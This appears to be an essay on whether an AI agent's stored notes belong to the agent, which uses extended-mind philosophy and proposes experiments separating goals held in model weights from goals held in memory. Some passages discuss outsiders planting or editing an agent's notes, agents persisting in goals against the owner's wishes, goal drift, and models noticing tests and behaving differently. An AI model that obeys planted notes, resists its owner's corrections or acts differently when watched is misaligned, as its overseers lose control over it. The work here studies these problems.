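Experiments with altered notes show that the contents of an external memory can change what a fixed model does, but not whether the memory is part of the agent or a tool the agent uses. Philosophers have argued about the same question for people and their notebooks since the 1990s, and some recent writers on AI doubt that the question has a single answer.

### Otto's notebook

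Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook he always carries, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga presumably believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as a stored memory does for her.

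Their principle is that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, so the movement on the screen replaces some of their mental work.

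Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does, as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin whose brain is identical to Otto's but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs despite their identical brains. This case is much like that of one model with two versions of goals.txt.

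Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things a person consults as part of the mind. They list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case, and an agent's notes have these features to different degrees.

When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. Many agents meet this condition because the harness loads the notes automatically or prompts the model to check them. Files that the model opens only in some sessions fit the condition less well.

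Another criterion is that the information is available without difficulty. A short goals.txt that the harness loads in full meets this easily, but in a large store the model has to search and may miss the right line. Clark and Chalmers accept that a person with a slow memory still has beliefs, but are reluctant to attribute a belief that she can retrieve only with effort and inconsistent success. For an agent, an evaluator could count how often a relevant line reaches the model's input.

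Otto automatically endorses what he finds in his notebook, and this is probably where an agent differs from him most. Das and colleagues' experiment showed that models don't always act on the goals in their notes. A cautious developer might want a model to trust its notes even less, because other people may be able to edit them. A model that checks its notes against the owner's latest request is probably safer, but if automatic endorsement is the condition, the notes are less clearly part of the agent.

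Finally, Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past, and it is there because he did. Whether a model consciously endorses anything is a separate controversy, but a weaker test is whether the model wrote the line itself after accepting the goal. The $500 line passes this test. Instruction files that people write fail it, and the memories that a background process extracts in Codex probably fail it too.

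Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, and they don't say definitively whether Otto believes an entry that somebody has tampered with. This condition decides the case of the colleague who changes $500 to $5,000, because the new figure guides the agent just as the old one did. If past endorsement is necessary, the new figure isn't yet the agent's own goal. Otherwise, the agent acquired a new goal when the colleague saved the file.

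The comparison with Otto is also imperfect because his entry is a belief, whereas the $500 line is a goal. Clark and Chalmers mention desires only briefly, when they suggest that a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals might be a case of extended desire. Otto also has only one notebook, but the same weights are used with every customer's store, so Clark and Chalmers's thesis seems to imply thousands of agents that share a model.

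One could avoid that result by insisting that the true agent is the core that stays the same wherever it goes. Clark and Chalmers discuss this view of people, which they call the "Naked Mind", and answer that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed. The cloud agent's core is a model with no particular goal concerning anyone's bill, so we can't explain Tuesday's shutdown without the note.

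### Whether a close connection makes something a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to something with being part of it. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is closely coupled to the muscle but isn't part of it. They argue that Otto could likewise use his notebook constantly and trust it completely without the notebook being part of his memory.

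Adams and Aizawa think the answer depends on the nature of the thing itself, so we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognitive processes involve content that, unlike a stop sign's, doesn't get its meaning from social convention, and that these processes are of particular causal kinds which, on the evidence so far, occur in brains and not in tools. DVD players, cameras and radios all process information, but differently from the brain and from one another, and Adams and Aizawa doubt that one science could cover them all.

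The $500 line is an English sentence with a conventional meaning, so it fails their test. But it isn't clear that the model passes. The model is a manufactured object like the file, and whether a network trained on text has any meanings of its own is disputed. Until this is settled, the test can't justify drawing the boundary between the model and its store.

The best response is probably Andy Clark's, in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*. He points out that nobody expects a single neuron in a monkey's visual system to think, yet it is part of a system that does. He and Chalmers asked whether the notebook belongs to a cognitive system, and a part of such a system needn't have every property that the whole requires. He adds that Adams and Aizawa must also appeal to coupling. Even if a component is of the right kind by nature, something has to determine which system it belongs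 to, and it is hard to see what could, other than its connections.

Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store images of text, which they can call up and read later. He thinks we would readily count these images as part of their memory even before they read them, although the text has its meaning by convention. If so, the conventional meaning of Otto's entries is no reason to exclude his notebook.

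Clark's reply suits the measures of goal-directedness because they score whole systems and don't require goals.txt to pursue anything by itself. Adams and Aizawa are right that causal influence isn't enough, since the usage report influences the shutdown as much as the note does. The four conditions give a reason to treat the note and the report differently, because the report is new every morning and the model has never endorsed it. However, the conditions can be met to different degrees, and Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases may be indeterminate or depend on the context.

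Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge of a fallacy but require more than tight coupling. They argue that cognition spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its semantic activity, roughly its use of meaningful symbols. An agent that notices an out-of-date note and corrects it would presumably come closer to meeting this condition than one that just follows the note.

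### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency always depends on an observer's choices. They start from a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer must make a further choice to establish each of these properties, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

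The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Whether the stick counts as part of the person depends on the activity. When she feels her way in the dark, she senses the floor through the stick, but when she examines the stick, it is an object to her. An agent's notes can change roles in the same way. The model follows them when it deals with an idle machine, but works on them when the owner asks it to tidy the file.

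Their other main example, from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, is a learning program that contains a neural network. One could draw the boundary around all the network's layers and the random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Jiang showed that important quantities, including the best policy, can change with the boundary. Language models also use a random number generator to pick outputs according to the network's probabilities. If a model follows its note 90% of the time and the generator is inside the agent, the entropy of its choice given the note is 0.33 nats. If the generator is outside and its numbers count as inputs, the entropy given the inputs is 0.

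Abel and colleagues treat the other properties more briefly:

- **Source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its own fall, whereas a bird is the source of its flapping. But Kenton and colleagues' method for finding such sources depends on which variables the causal graph includes.
- **Goal.** Every system has some goal interpretation, as McGregor and colleagues prove, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Observers therefore need another principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.
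- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs. One observer may call this adapting, while another may say that the rule never changes. The agent with a log raised the same problem.

The argument about boundaries is less conclusive than it may seem, because the scores for a model with and without its memory could both be correct, for different systems. A person weighs more with her coat on, but that doesn't make weight depend on one's point of view, since the two weights belong to different objects. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and base their argument on all four properties. Choices about goals and adaptation are harder to answer this way, because they can change the verdict on the same system.

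Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they don't show that every choice is equally good. They offer no formal proof and don't define a frame exactly. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard.

### Doubts about measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask how detailed a goal is and what would satisfy it. For example, they ask whether having the legal rights to some cheese would satisfy a mouse's goal of obtaining cheese. The cloud agent's goal raises the same kind of problem, because the agent could keep the bill under $500 by moving a machine to another department's account.

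They also argue that a system's goal need not be entirely inside it. For example, a mouse may search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. Different systems can also have the same goal in different internal forms. Two cloud agents might behave identically although one has the goal of a low bill in its weights and the other has it in goals.txt. An evaluator who examined only the weights would miss the second agent's goal.

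To show how hard it is to find goals inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but these did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that goals aren't directly encoded. The evidence is rather weak because, as they acknowledge, the failure might come from the choice of classifier. An observer could presumably tell the networks apart by giving them examples to classify.

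Their technical objections include variants of the mouse example in which the grid has no cheese. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse reaches it whichever way it goes, so random moves serve the goal of getting there as well as any others. They argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise its choices. This limits what we can learn from one environment, but an experimenter can put the mouse in another grid where its moves matter, just as she can make an agent's frozen memory writable again.

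The case is harder when two mice respond to each other's moves. The causal graph then contains a cycle, and the joint probability no longer splits into simple factors. Rajcic and Søgaard say that methods from game theory can handle this only under strong assumptions and with computation that grows exponentially. Two agents that share a memory store might raise the same problem. If each agent reacts only to earlier moves, a graph with separate variables for each step has no cycle, but each agent's best policy still depends on the other's. An evaluator could treat both agents and the store as one system, but the score would then describe the pair rather than either agent.

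Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, by observing features such as persistence. Their proposal still requires choosing a boundary, because researchers must decide whether a simulated agent keeps its notes between runs. They also accept that existing measures may be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings.

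### Choosing a boundary by what it predicts

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, which is an objective fact about a person's insides. On the other, it is more like having style. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he defends a position in between, on which beliefs are real patterns in behaviour.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which form regular bars except for some errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but a description of the bars has to list only the errors. By a standard calculation, this takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 if a quarter are wrong. If half are wrong, nothing is saved. Whether a description saves bits is not up to observers, although they can look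 for different patterns. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's view, likewise holds that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models a system for a given observer.

This suggests that one boundary is better than another if it predicts new behaviour, including behaviour after interventions, more accurately with an equally complex description. Dennett gives an example of such an intervention, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does, and the same sign draws fewer people in Tokyo than in New York. An experimenter could similarly reword the $500 line without changing its meaning, then change the figure, and compare the effects.

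A calculation shows why interventions matter. Suppose the model writes down every instruction correctly and follows its note in 19 sessions out of 20. The machine is idle every morning, and the note contains the $500 line unless somebody changes it to the launch line. Each description below assigns 95% probability to the action it predicts. The numbers are the negative log probability, in nats, that each description assigns to the actions in 20 sessions. Lower is better, and assigning 50% to each action would give 13.9.

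| Description | Boundary | Note unchanged | Experimenter edits the note | Owner gives a new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wants a low bill | model alone | 4.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| The model follows its current note | model alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The model with the $500 note wants a low bill | model with fixed memory | 4.0 | no prediction | no prediction |
| The agent pursues the owner's latest instruction | model with changing memory | 4.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 |

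All four descriptions are equally accurate as long as nobody changes the note. If someone edits it, the descriptions that depend on its current content make different predictions from those that don't. "The model follows its current note" is never less accurate than the others, but the evaluator has to read the note before each prediction. A fair comparison of the effort each description takes should count the note, whether the boundary puts it inside or outside the agent. If the notes are long and the owner's messages are short, the last description may be the better choice, provided that only the model writes to the store.

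Even if agency is relative to a frame, some boundaries are less useful than others. Suppose an evaluator counts the usage report as part of the agent and doesn't record its content. If the machine is idle on half of all mornings and busy on the rest, the shutdowns look random to her, and she can't predict them better than chance.

### Where prediction doesn't settle the choice

A boundary around the model alone and a boundary around the model and its memory can, in principle, predict behaviour equally well. If an evaluator knows the model's whole policy and the procedures for reading and updating the store, she can calculate how the model behaves as its memory changes by summing over the possible writes. Both boundaries then give the same predictions of external actions, so observing more of those actions cannot help her choose between them. Prediction can help her choose only between shorter,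 approximate descriptions, and the best approximation depends on what she can observe and calculate.

Two approximate descriptions can also predict equally well. Dennett imagines two observers who attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person. Each makes some wrong predictions and dismisses them as noise. He argues that both could predict well over the long run while disagreeing even about matters of life and death, and that no deeper fact would determine which is right. The choice between their descriptions would then be pragmatic.

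Suppose two evaluators draw different boundaries around the cloud agent. They make the same correct prediction in 90 sessions out of 100, and in the other ten they disagree and each is right five times, so both are right 95% of the time. If they next disagree about whether the agent will delete the backups, the owner can't use their records to decide whom to believe. Further interventions might show that one evaluator predicts better, but Dennett's point is that they needn't always do so.

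The best boundary may also depend on the decision at hand. A developer considering retraining needs to know how the model behaves with many different notes, including none, so the model alone is the natural system to study. If a model that starts with an empty store writes a harmful goal in one session out of 50, deleting the existing notes won't fix the cause. If it misbehaves only with a note an outsider planted, removing the note may be enough, though the developer might still want a model that resists such notes.

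An operator repairing one misbehaving agent would probably start by studying the model with its memory held fixed. She could delete one line of memory at a time and see which deletion changes the behaviour. But the goal might return if the model can recover it from other records, as Bei and colleagues' agent may have done. To find out whether the change in behaviour will last, she has to study the model over several sessions while its memory changes.

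Responsibility depends on facts that may make no difference to prediction. If the colleague changed $500 to $5,000 by mistake and the agent then left 20 idle machines running, an evaluator may need only the edited file to predict what the agent did. Whether to blame the colleague depends on whether he had permission to edit the file. The owner may also be at fault for not checking it, and the developer for not restricting who could write to it. All three people are outside the agent under each of the boundaries.

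## An experiment to separate the model's contribution from the memory's

Whether to retrain a model or delete its memory depends on how much of the agent's goal comes from the model's weights and how much from the memory. A laboratory can estimate this by running every combination of several models and several memories. No published study appears to have done this and also scored which goal the agents pursued, but several have carried out parts of the design.

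### The crossed design

The cloud-computing agent can serve as the test case. Goal a is to keep the monthly bill low, and goal b is to keep every machine ready for a launch. The laboratory picks two models, A and B, and has each work for ten sessions under each goal while keeping its own notes, producing four kinds of store. Both models then read all four kinds. Each model writes under both goals because, if A had written all the notes about the bill and B all the notes about the launch, a difference between stores could come from either the goal or the writer.

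A test run consists of ten new sessions, with the context cleared between them. In most sessions a machine sits idle and the goals conflict, because shutting it down would keep the bill low but leaving it on would help the launch. In a few sessions both goals favor the same action, such as restarting a crashed machine that the company needs. These sessions test whether the agent can do the job at all. The owner's requests, the usage reports and the permitted external actions are the same in every arm. This keeps the scores comparable, as the calculations with MEG showed.

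The laboratory fixes the scoring rule before the first run. For instance, a run counts as pursuing a if the agent favors a in at least 80% of its conflict sessions, as pursuing b if it favors b in at least 80%, and otherwise as pursuing neither. The rule should use the agent's actions and ignore what it says about its goals, because the two can differ. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A judge model rated the answer as a strong or absolute commitment to policy in every run, but in 3% to 6% of runs the agent broke the policy when somebody pushed back.

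Each combination of model and store goes through several arms:

- **Intact:** the model reads the store and can update it.
- **Read-only:** the model reads the same store, but the harness rejects any writes.
- **Wiped:** the store is empty.
- **Shuffled:** the store contains the same words in random order.

The experiment includes a shuffled arm because an empty store differs from a full one in length as well as content. Shuffling can leave a goal readable, since the original order of "bill $500 under monthly keep" is easy to guess, so real notes on another subject make a good additional control. *PersistBench* (2026) swapped stored memories at random between test cases, which sharply reduced the failures that the original memories had caused. A more precise test deletes only the line with the goal. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar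 test, in which two models worked from the same file of eight shopping procedures, either complete or with one procedure removed.

The intact, read-only and shuffled arms each have eight combinations of reader, writer and goal, and the wiped arm adds one cell for each of the two readers. That makes 26 cells, or 2,600 runs at 100 runs per cell. Kang and colleagues completed 5,760 runs, though each was only a three-turn exchange.

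Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports that in the project's earlier experiments nothing read the stored memories, so the arm that was supposed to have memory ran without it. In another comparison, memory seemed to raise accuracy by 37 points because someone had fixed the answer-extraction code in only one arm. With the same code in both arms, the gain was one point. A laboratory should therefore log what the model receives, use the same scoring code everywhere and run the arms in random order.

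The experiment should also confirm that the test can detect a difference. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) required scores to fall when they removed the memory, recover when they supplied the right evidence, and fall further as they corrupted more of the store. These checks exposed four bugs before the main experiment.

### What each hypothesis predicts

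The goal might be in the weights, in the memory, or in the combination of the two. There might also be no goal beyond obeying whatever text the model reads. In the table, the weights hypothesis assumes that training gave model A goal a and model B goal b.

| Arm | Weights | Memory | Pairing | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | A pursues a and B pursues b, whatever the store | both models pursue the store's goal | a goal appears only in some combinations, such as A with notes that A wrote | both models pursue the store's goal |
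| Read-only | same as intact | same as intact, unless the agent's own updates matter | weaker than intact if the goal depends on the model revising its notes | same as intact |
| Wiped | same as intact | neither goal | neither goal | neither goal, unless other text supplies one |
| Shuffled | same as intact | neither goal | neither goal | neither goal, apart from fragments that still read as instructions |

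The memory and obedience columns are almost identical, so the crossed design can't separate these two hypotheses without further tests.

Real agents will probably show a mixture. Suppose A has a weak tendency to save money and receives notes about the launch. In the first session it might save money 20% of the time. If it can edit the notes, it might gradually tone down the line about the launch and be saving money 60% of the time by the tenth session. In the read-only arm it would still save money 20% of the time. Neither the weights alone nor the original notes alone would explain the 60%, and an experimenter who looked only at averages over all ten sessions could miss the change.

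### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They give the share of runs that pursue goal a, with 100 runs in each cell.

| | Memory a | Memory b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The memory effect is the average change from swapping the memory, the model effect is the average change from swapping the model, and the interaction is the amount by which the memory effect differs between models:

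memory effect = ½ · [(0.9 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.1)] = 0.7

model effect = ½ · [(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.2 − 0.1)] = 0.1

interaction = (0.9 − 0.2) − (0.8 − 0.1) = 0

The variance of each cell is p(1 − p)/100, and the four variances add up to 0.005. The standard error is ½ · √0.005 ≈ 0.035 for the memory and model effects and √0.005 ≈ 0.071 for the interaction. The 95% intervals are therefore 0.63 to 0.77 for the memory effect, 0.03 to 0.17 for the model effect, and −0.14 to 0.14 for the interaction.

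These results would rule out the hypothesis that the goal lies only in the weights, because changing the memory changes what most runs pursue. They would be weaker evidence against pairing, because an interaction as large as the model effect could still exist. Halving the width of the interaction's interval would take 400 runs per cell.

The effects depend on which models and stores the laboratory picked, so they do not show that seven-eighths of the goal is in the memory. If B were a model that ignored its notes, the memory effect would be much smaller, although A and the notes would be the same. Studies of persona prompts, which tell a model what character to play, show how much such shares can vary. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in personality scores and the choice of model for less than 3%. In the four-model simulations of *Disentangling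 Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the model explained 32% of the variance in behaviour and the persona 6%.

The four cells also don't show what A does without any notes. If A pursues goal a in 15% of runs with an empty store, the notes about the bill create the goal. If it does so in 60%, A already leans towards saving money, and the notes about the launch suppress this. The cells also don't show what the agent does when it doesn't pursue goal a. With memory b, A pursues goal a in only 20% of runs, but in the other 80% it might pursue b or nothing in particular.

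The standard errors assume that the 100 runs in a cell are independent. They probably aren't if they share a store, because one badly worded note could affect all of them. It would be better to use 20 separately written stores per cell, with five runs on each. If the correlation between runs on the same store is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 · 0.3 = 2.2 and the standard errors by a factor of about 1.5. With different stores in every cell, the interval for the model effect would then run from roughly 0 to 0.2. Giving both models copies of the same stores would narrow it, because much of the variation between stores would cancel when comparing the models.

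### What partial versions have found

Goyal and Ray come closest to the full crossing. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turn the same 48 made-up histories into memory, either as free-form notes or as records with fixed fields. Each model then answered questions from its own memory and from the other's. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Format | Reader | Llama wrote the memory | Qwen wrote the memory |
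|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

For the notes, the formulas above give an effect of 11.6 points for the writer and 2.0 for the reader, with an interaction of 3.4. With fixed records, the writer's effect almost disappears and the reader's rises to 14.3 points. The models and histories are the same in both cases, so which effect is larger can depend on the format of the memory. The readers also accessed the two formats in different ways, which may explain part of the change. Goyal and Ray scored correct answers, so their results measure competence rather than goals.

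Kang and colleagues tested three models, each with and without the same memory. The memory described a conscientious assistant and recorded three occasions when the assistant had refused to cut corners. It raised compliance with policy by 5.8 points for Gemma 4 and by 1.2 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and lowered it by 0.2 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Only the change for Gemma 4 was statistically significant.

Testing for an interaction requires comparing the effects directly, because an effect can be significant in one model and not in another even when there is no interaction. The memory's effects on Gemma and GLM differ by 6.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the published estimates as independent, so the memory probably affected the two models differently. The effects may be small because the task instructions contained the rules in every arm, and all three models complied more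 than 90% of the time even without the memory.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) swapped either the memories or the persona prompts of agents running on the same model in a simulated social network (*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*). Across 20 pairs, either swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and swapping memories moved it slightly further than swapping prompts. This is good evidence that accumulated memories can carry a stable way of behaving, but the agents had no assigned goals and the experiment didn't compare models with different weights.

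The takeover experiments in the simulated investment fund measured pursuit of a goal, but all used one older model's history. A laboratory would therefore have to combine Goyal and Ray's crossed design with the kind of scoring Menon and colleagues used.

### Telling a held goal from obedience

An agent that only follows its notes behaves the same as one that itself has the goal written in them, as long as the notes stay accurate and the usual plan works. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change who wrote the note, what the note contains, or what the plan achieves.

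#### Varying the author

The harness could attribute the line "keep the monthly bill under $500" to the owner, the model, an unknown outsider or a web page. An agent that obeys any text it reads will act on the line in all four cases, while one that obeys its owner will act on it mainly when the owner seems to have written it.

The experimenter should also vary who cancels the goal. Suppose that after the agent has spent ten sessions saving money, someone adds the line "Stop economising" to the memory store. If the agent ignores the line when an outsider writes it but complies when the owner does, it is probably obeying the owner. If it keeps economising against the owner's clear wishes, the goal no longer depends on the instruction that introduced it, which would concern most developers.

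Testing only whose instructions a model follows would be a poor way to predict whether it will keep to a goal. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next best, yet it readily adopted an earlier model's drift when it took over a run. Some models that resisted drift better did very poorly at following the system prompt over the user.

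#### Damaging the note

The experimenter changes $500 to $5,000 in the note but leaves the owner's original email where the agent can find it. An agent that obeys the note will accept the new figure, while one that holds the original goal might notice the discrepancy, correct the note, and keep shutting down idle machines.

This test is informative only if the agent could recover the goal from another source. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a small test in which experimenters altered entries in an agent's memory during research tasks. When they changed the plan just after the agent had recorded it, the agent carried out the altered plan without objection. When they changed a fact that the agent had verified several steps earlier, it often noticed, because the search results supporting the fact were still in the conversation. An agent that starts a new session with only the damaged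 note has nothing to check it against, so its failure to restore the note is little evidence about its goal.

The agent might also restore a note out of general tidiness. As a control, the experimenter can damage a line of the same length that is unrelated to the goal, such as the owner's preferred date format, and leave the correct version in another email. If the agent repairs both lines equally often, it is probably just keeping its notes accurate. Repairing the goal line much more often would be better evidence that the agent cares about the bill in particular.

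#### Changing the world

In this test, the store contains the goal and the plan "shut down machine 7 whenever it is idle." Stopping the machine overnight saves $4. The cloud provider then introduces a $10 restart fee and mentions it in the daily report, so each overnight shutdown now loses $6. An agent that simply follows the plan will keep shutting the machine down, but one that uses the plan to serve the goal will leave it on.

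Psychologists use a related test, outcome devaluation, to separate goal-directed action from habit. They train somebody to perform an action that earns a reward, then make the reward worthless. The person stops if the action is goal-directed but continues if it is habitual. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) suggests two versions for language-model agents: removing the reward in a separate phase without comment, or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. For the cloud agent, the provider might grant a free credit that covers any bill until the end of the year. Announcing the change is simpler, but it gives the agent another piece of text to obey. Without an announcement, the agent has to discover and record the change, so the test also depends on how well the agent learns.

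A system could pass these tests by reading the line "keep the monthly bill under $500" intelligently, without holding the goal in any deeper sense. A more demanding test combines them. The experimenter deletes the goal from the store but leaves the plan, keeps the owner's email available, and introduces the restart fee. A system that only follows its notes will keep shutting down machine 7, because its notes contain only the plan. A system that abandons the plan because the plan no longer saves money must have recovered the goal from elsewhere and used it to judge the plan. Such a system could still be obeying the email, so the experimenter should also check whether it looks for the email when nothing in the session prompts it to.

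### Confounds

#### Competence

Memory makes an agent more capable as well as telling it what to aim for. The cloud agent, for example, might know the command for shutting down a machine only when it has its notes. The same problem led Arghal and colleagues to test capability before interpreting failures in their mazes.

The following figures are again invented. With an intact store, the agent pursues the low bill in 72% of runs, the launch goal in 8% and neither in 20%. With an empty store, the figures are 45%, 5% and 50%. The share of runs in which it pursues the low bill falls by 27 points, but among runs in which it pursues either goal, that share is 90% in both arms. This suggests that the agent lost ability but kept its preference, though the runs that succeed without notes may be unusual.

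It is safer to prevent the problem by putting the commands and machine names in the system prompt in every arm, so that the stores differ only in the goal. Sessions where both goals require the same action provide a check, because success in them should be about equal across arms. Comparing only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, as Choi and colleagues did, removes another part of the difference.

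#### Unfamiliar notes

A model may use another model's notes badly because of how they are written. According to *Rosetta Memory* (2026), entries with the same meaning can lead the same model to different results. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents benefited from memories written by other models but did best with their own. In the crossed design, this effect would appear as an interaction between model and memory, and an experimenter could mistake it for a goal that belongs to the two together.

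The style of notes may matter less than the information they retain. Goyal and Ray found that Llama did 9.9 points better with Qwen's notes than with its own, because Qwen's retained more of the relevant information. Rewriting notes in the reader's style didn't help, though they tested this only partially. They attribute about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes to the writing stage.

A laboratory can have a third model paraphrase every memory store into the same plain style, or record the goal in fixed fields (the aim, the amount, who set it and when). Either method also removes habits and phrasing that might help a model and its memory together sustain a goal, so it would be worth testing the original notes too. If an interaction appears with the originals but not with the paraphrases, wording is the likely cause.

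#### Leaks through other files

Emptying the store doesn't remove the goal if the goal also appears in a log, an email, the command history or a file from an earlier run. Even a list of switched-off machines is a clue to the goal. The laboratory should restore the whole environment from the same saved copy before each run, and reset the machines between sessions, so that only the store carries information forward. Martin and colleagues' artifact-free control is a more formal version of this precaution.

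One simple check is to put a different random code word in each store. The code word should appear in the model's input whenever the model reads that store, and never in any other arm. This would catch copied files, but not a goal that the agent infers from indirect evidence. To test for such evidence, the experimenter could give the contents of the wiped environment to a separate model and ask it to guess the agent's previous goal. If it guesses right much more than half the time, the environment still contains clues.

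#### Noticing the test

A model might detect that it is in an experiment and behave more cautiously. This would matter most if it happened more in some arms than in others, which is likely because a file of scrambled words or a goal that contradicts the log looks odd. Notes about another company or a file that seems to have failed to load would be less conspicuous than scrambled text.

Telling the model about a swap may not make much difference. In one condition, Kang and colleagues told the agent that its underlying system had recently changed and instructed it to keep to its documented principles. This didn't significantly change compliance for any of their three models. But the message gave an ordinary explanation for the change, and a model that suspected a safety test might react differently.

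The experimenter can at least measure suspicion by copying the final state after each run and asking the copy whether anything seemed artificial, so that the question can't affect the run. She can then compare the arms again using only the runs with no sign of suspicion. This can't rule out suspicion that a model doesn't express. Any difference that remains would still be more convincing if it also appeared in records of ordinary use.

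### A prediction contest between boundaries

The crossed design estimates effects for the models and memory stores in the experiment. The laboratory can also compare agent boundaries by testing how well descriptions based on each boundary predict held-out runs.

A simple version uses the invented figures from the worked example. A forecaster gives the probability that a run will pursue goal a. The score is again the average negative log probability, so lower is better.

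| What the forecaster knows | Best forecasts of goal a | Average loss per run (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the model nor the memory | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| The model | 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B | 0.688 |
| The memory | 0.85 for a, 0.15 for b | 0.423 |
| Both | the four cell values | 0.413 |

A forecaster who knows the memory avoids most of the avoidable loss, but knowing which model is running hardly helps. In a real contest, the forecasters would have to estimate these probabilities from some of the runs and use them to predict the rest.

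For the full contest, three teams each study the same set of runs and write a description of at most 300 words. The team for the model alone describes how the model responds to the requests and notes it reads. The team for the model with fixed memory examines one saved store and describes the goal of that model and store together. The team for the model with changing memory describes how the agent's behaviour develops in response to outside events. One separate language model turns all three descriptions into probabilities for the agent's external actions, so that no team can win just by using a more complicated forecasting method.

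The teams also need different information when they make their predictions. For each session, the forecaster for the model alone sees the request, the usage report and the notes that the harness loads. The forecaster for fixed memory sees the request and the report, and assumes that the store hasn't changed. The forecaster for changing memory sees the requests and reports from every session so far, but never the store. The laboratory should also publish how much text each forecaster used.

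The organisers should leave whole kinds of intervention out of the runs that the teams study, because otherwise a team could do well by listing what happened last time. If the teams have seen the owner change the goal, for example, the contest might test what happens when an outsider edits the note, when the restart fee appears, or when the agent is given a goal it has never had. The organisers should also score each kind of intervention separately. The forecaster that reads the notes has an advantage when an outsider edits them, so a single total would depend mostly on how many edited sessions the organisers included.

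The contest should also test forecasts at different distances into the future, because forecasters can't read notes the agent hasn't written yet. Suppose an agent follows its current note 95% of the time. In each session there is a 5% chance that it rewrites "keep the bill under $500" as "keep the machines available", and it never changes the line back. A forecaster who can read the note for the next session has an expected loss of 0.20 nats. After ten chances to rewrite the line, the probability that the original survives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the agent will shut down an idle machine about 59% of the time. A forecaster who assumes that today's note will still be there puts this probability at 95% and has an expected loss of 1.26 nats, compared with 0.68 nats for one who allows for the rewriting and puts it at 59%.

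An owner who reads the agent's notes every morning may therefore do best with a description of the model alone, but an owner who leaves the agent unattended for weeks needs a description of how its memory changes.
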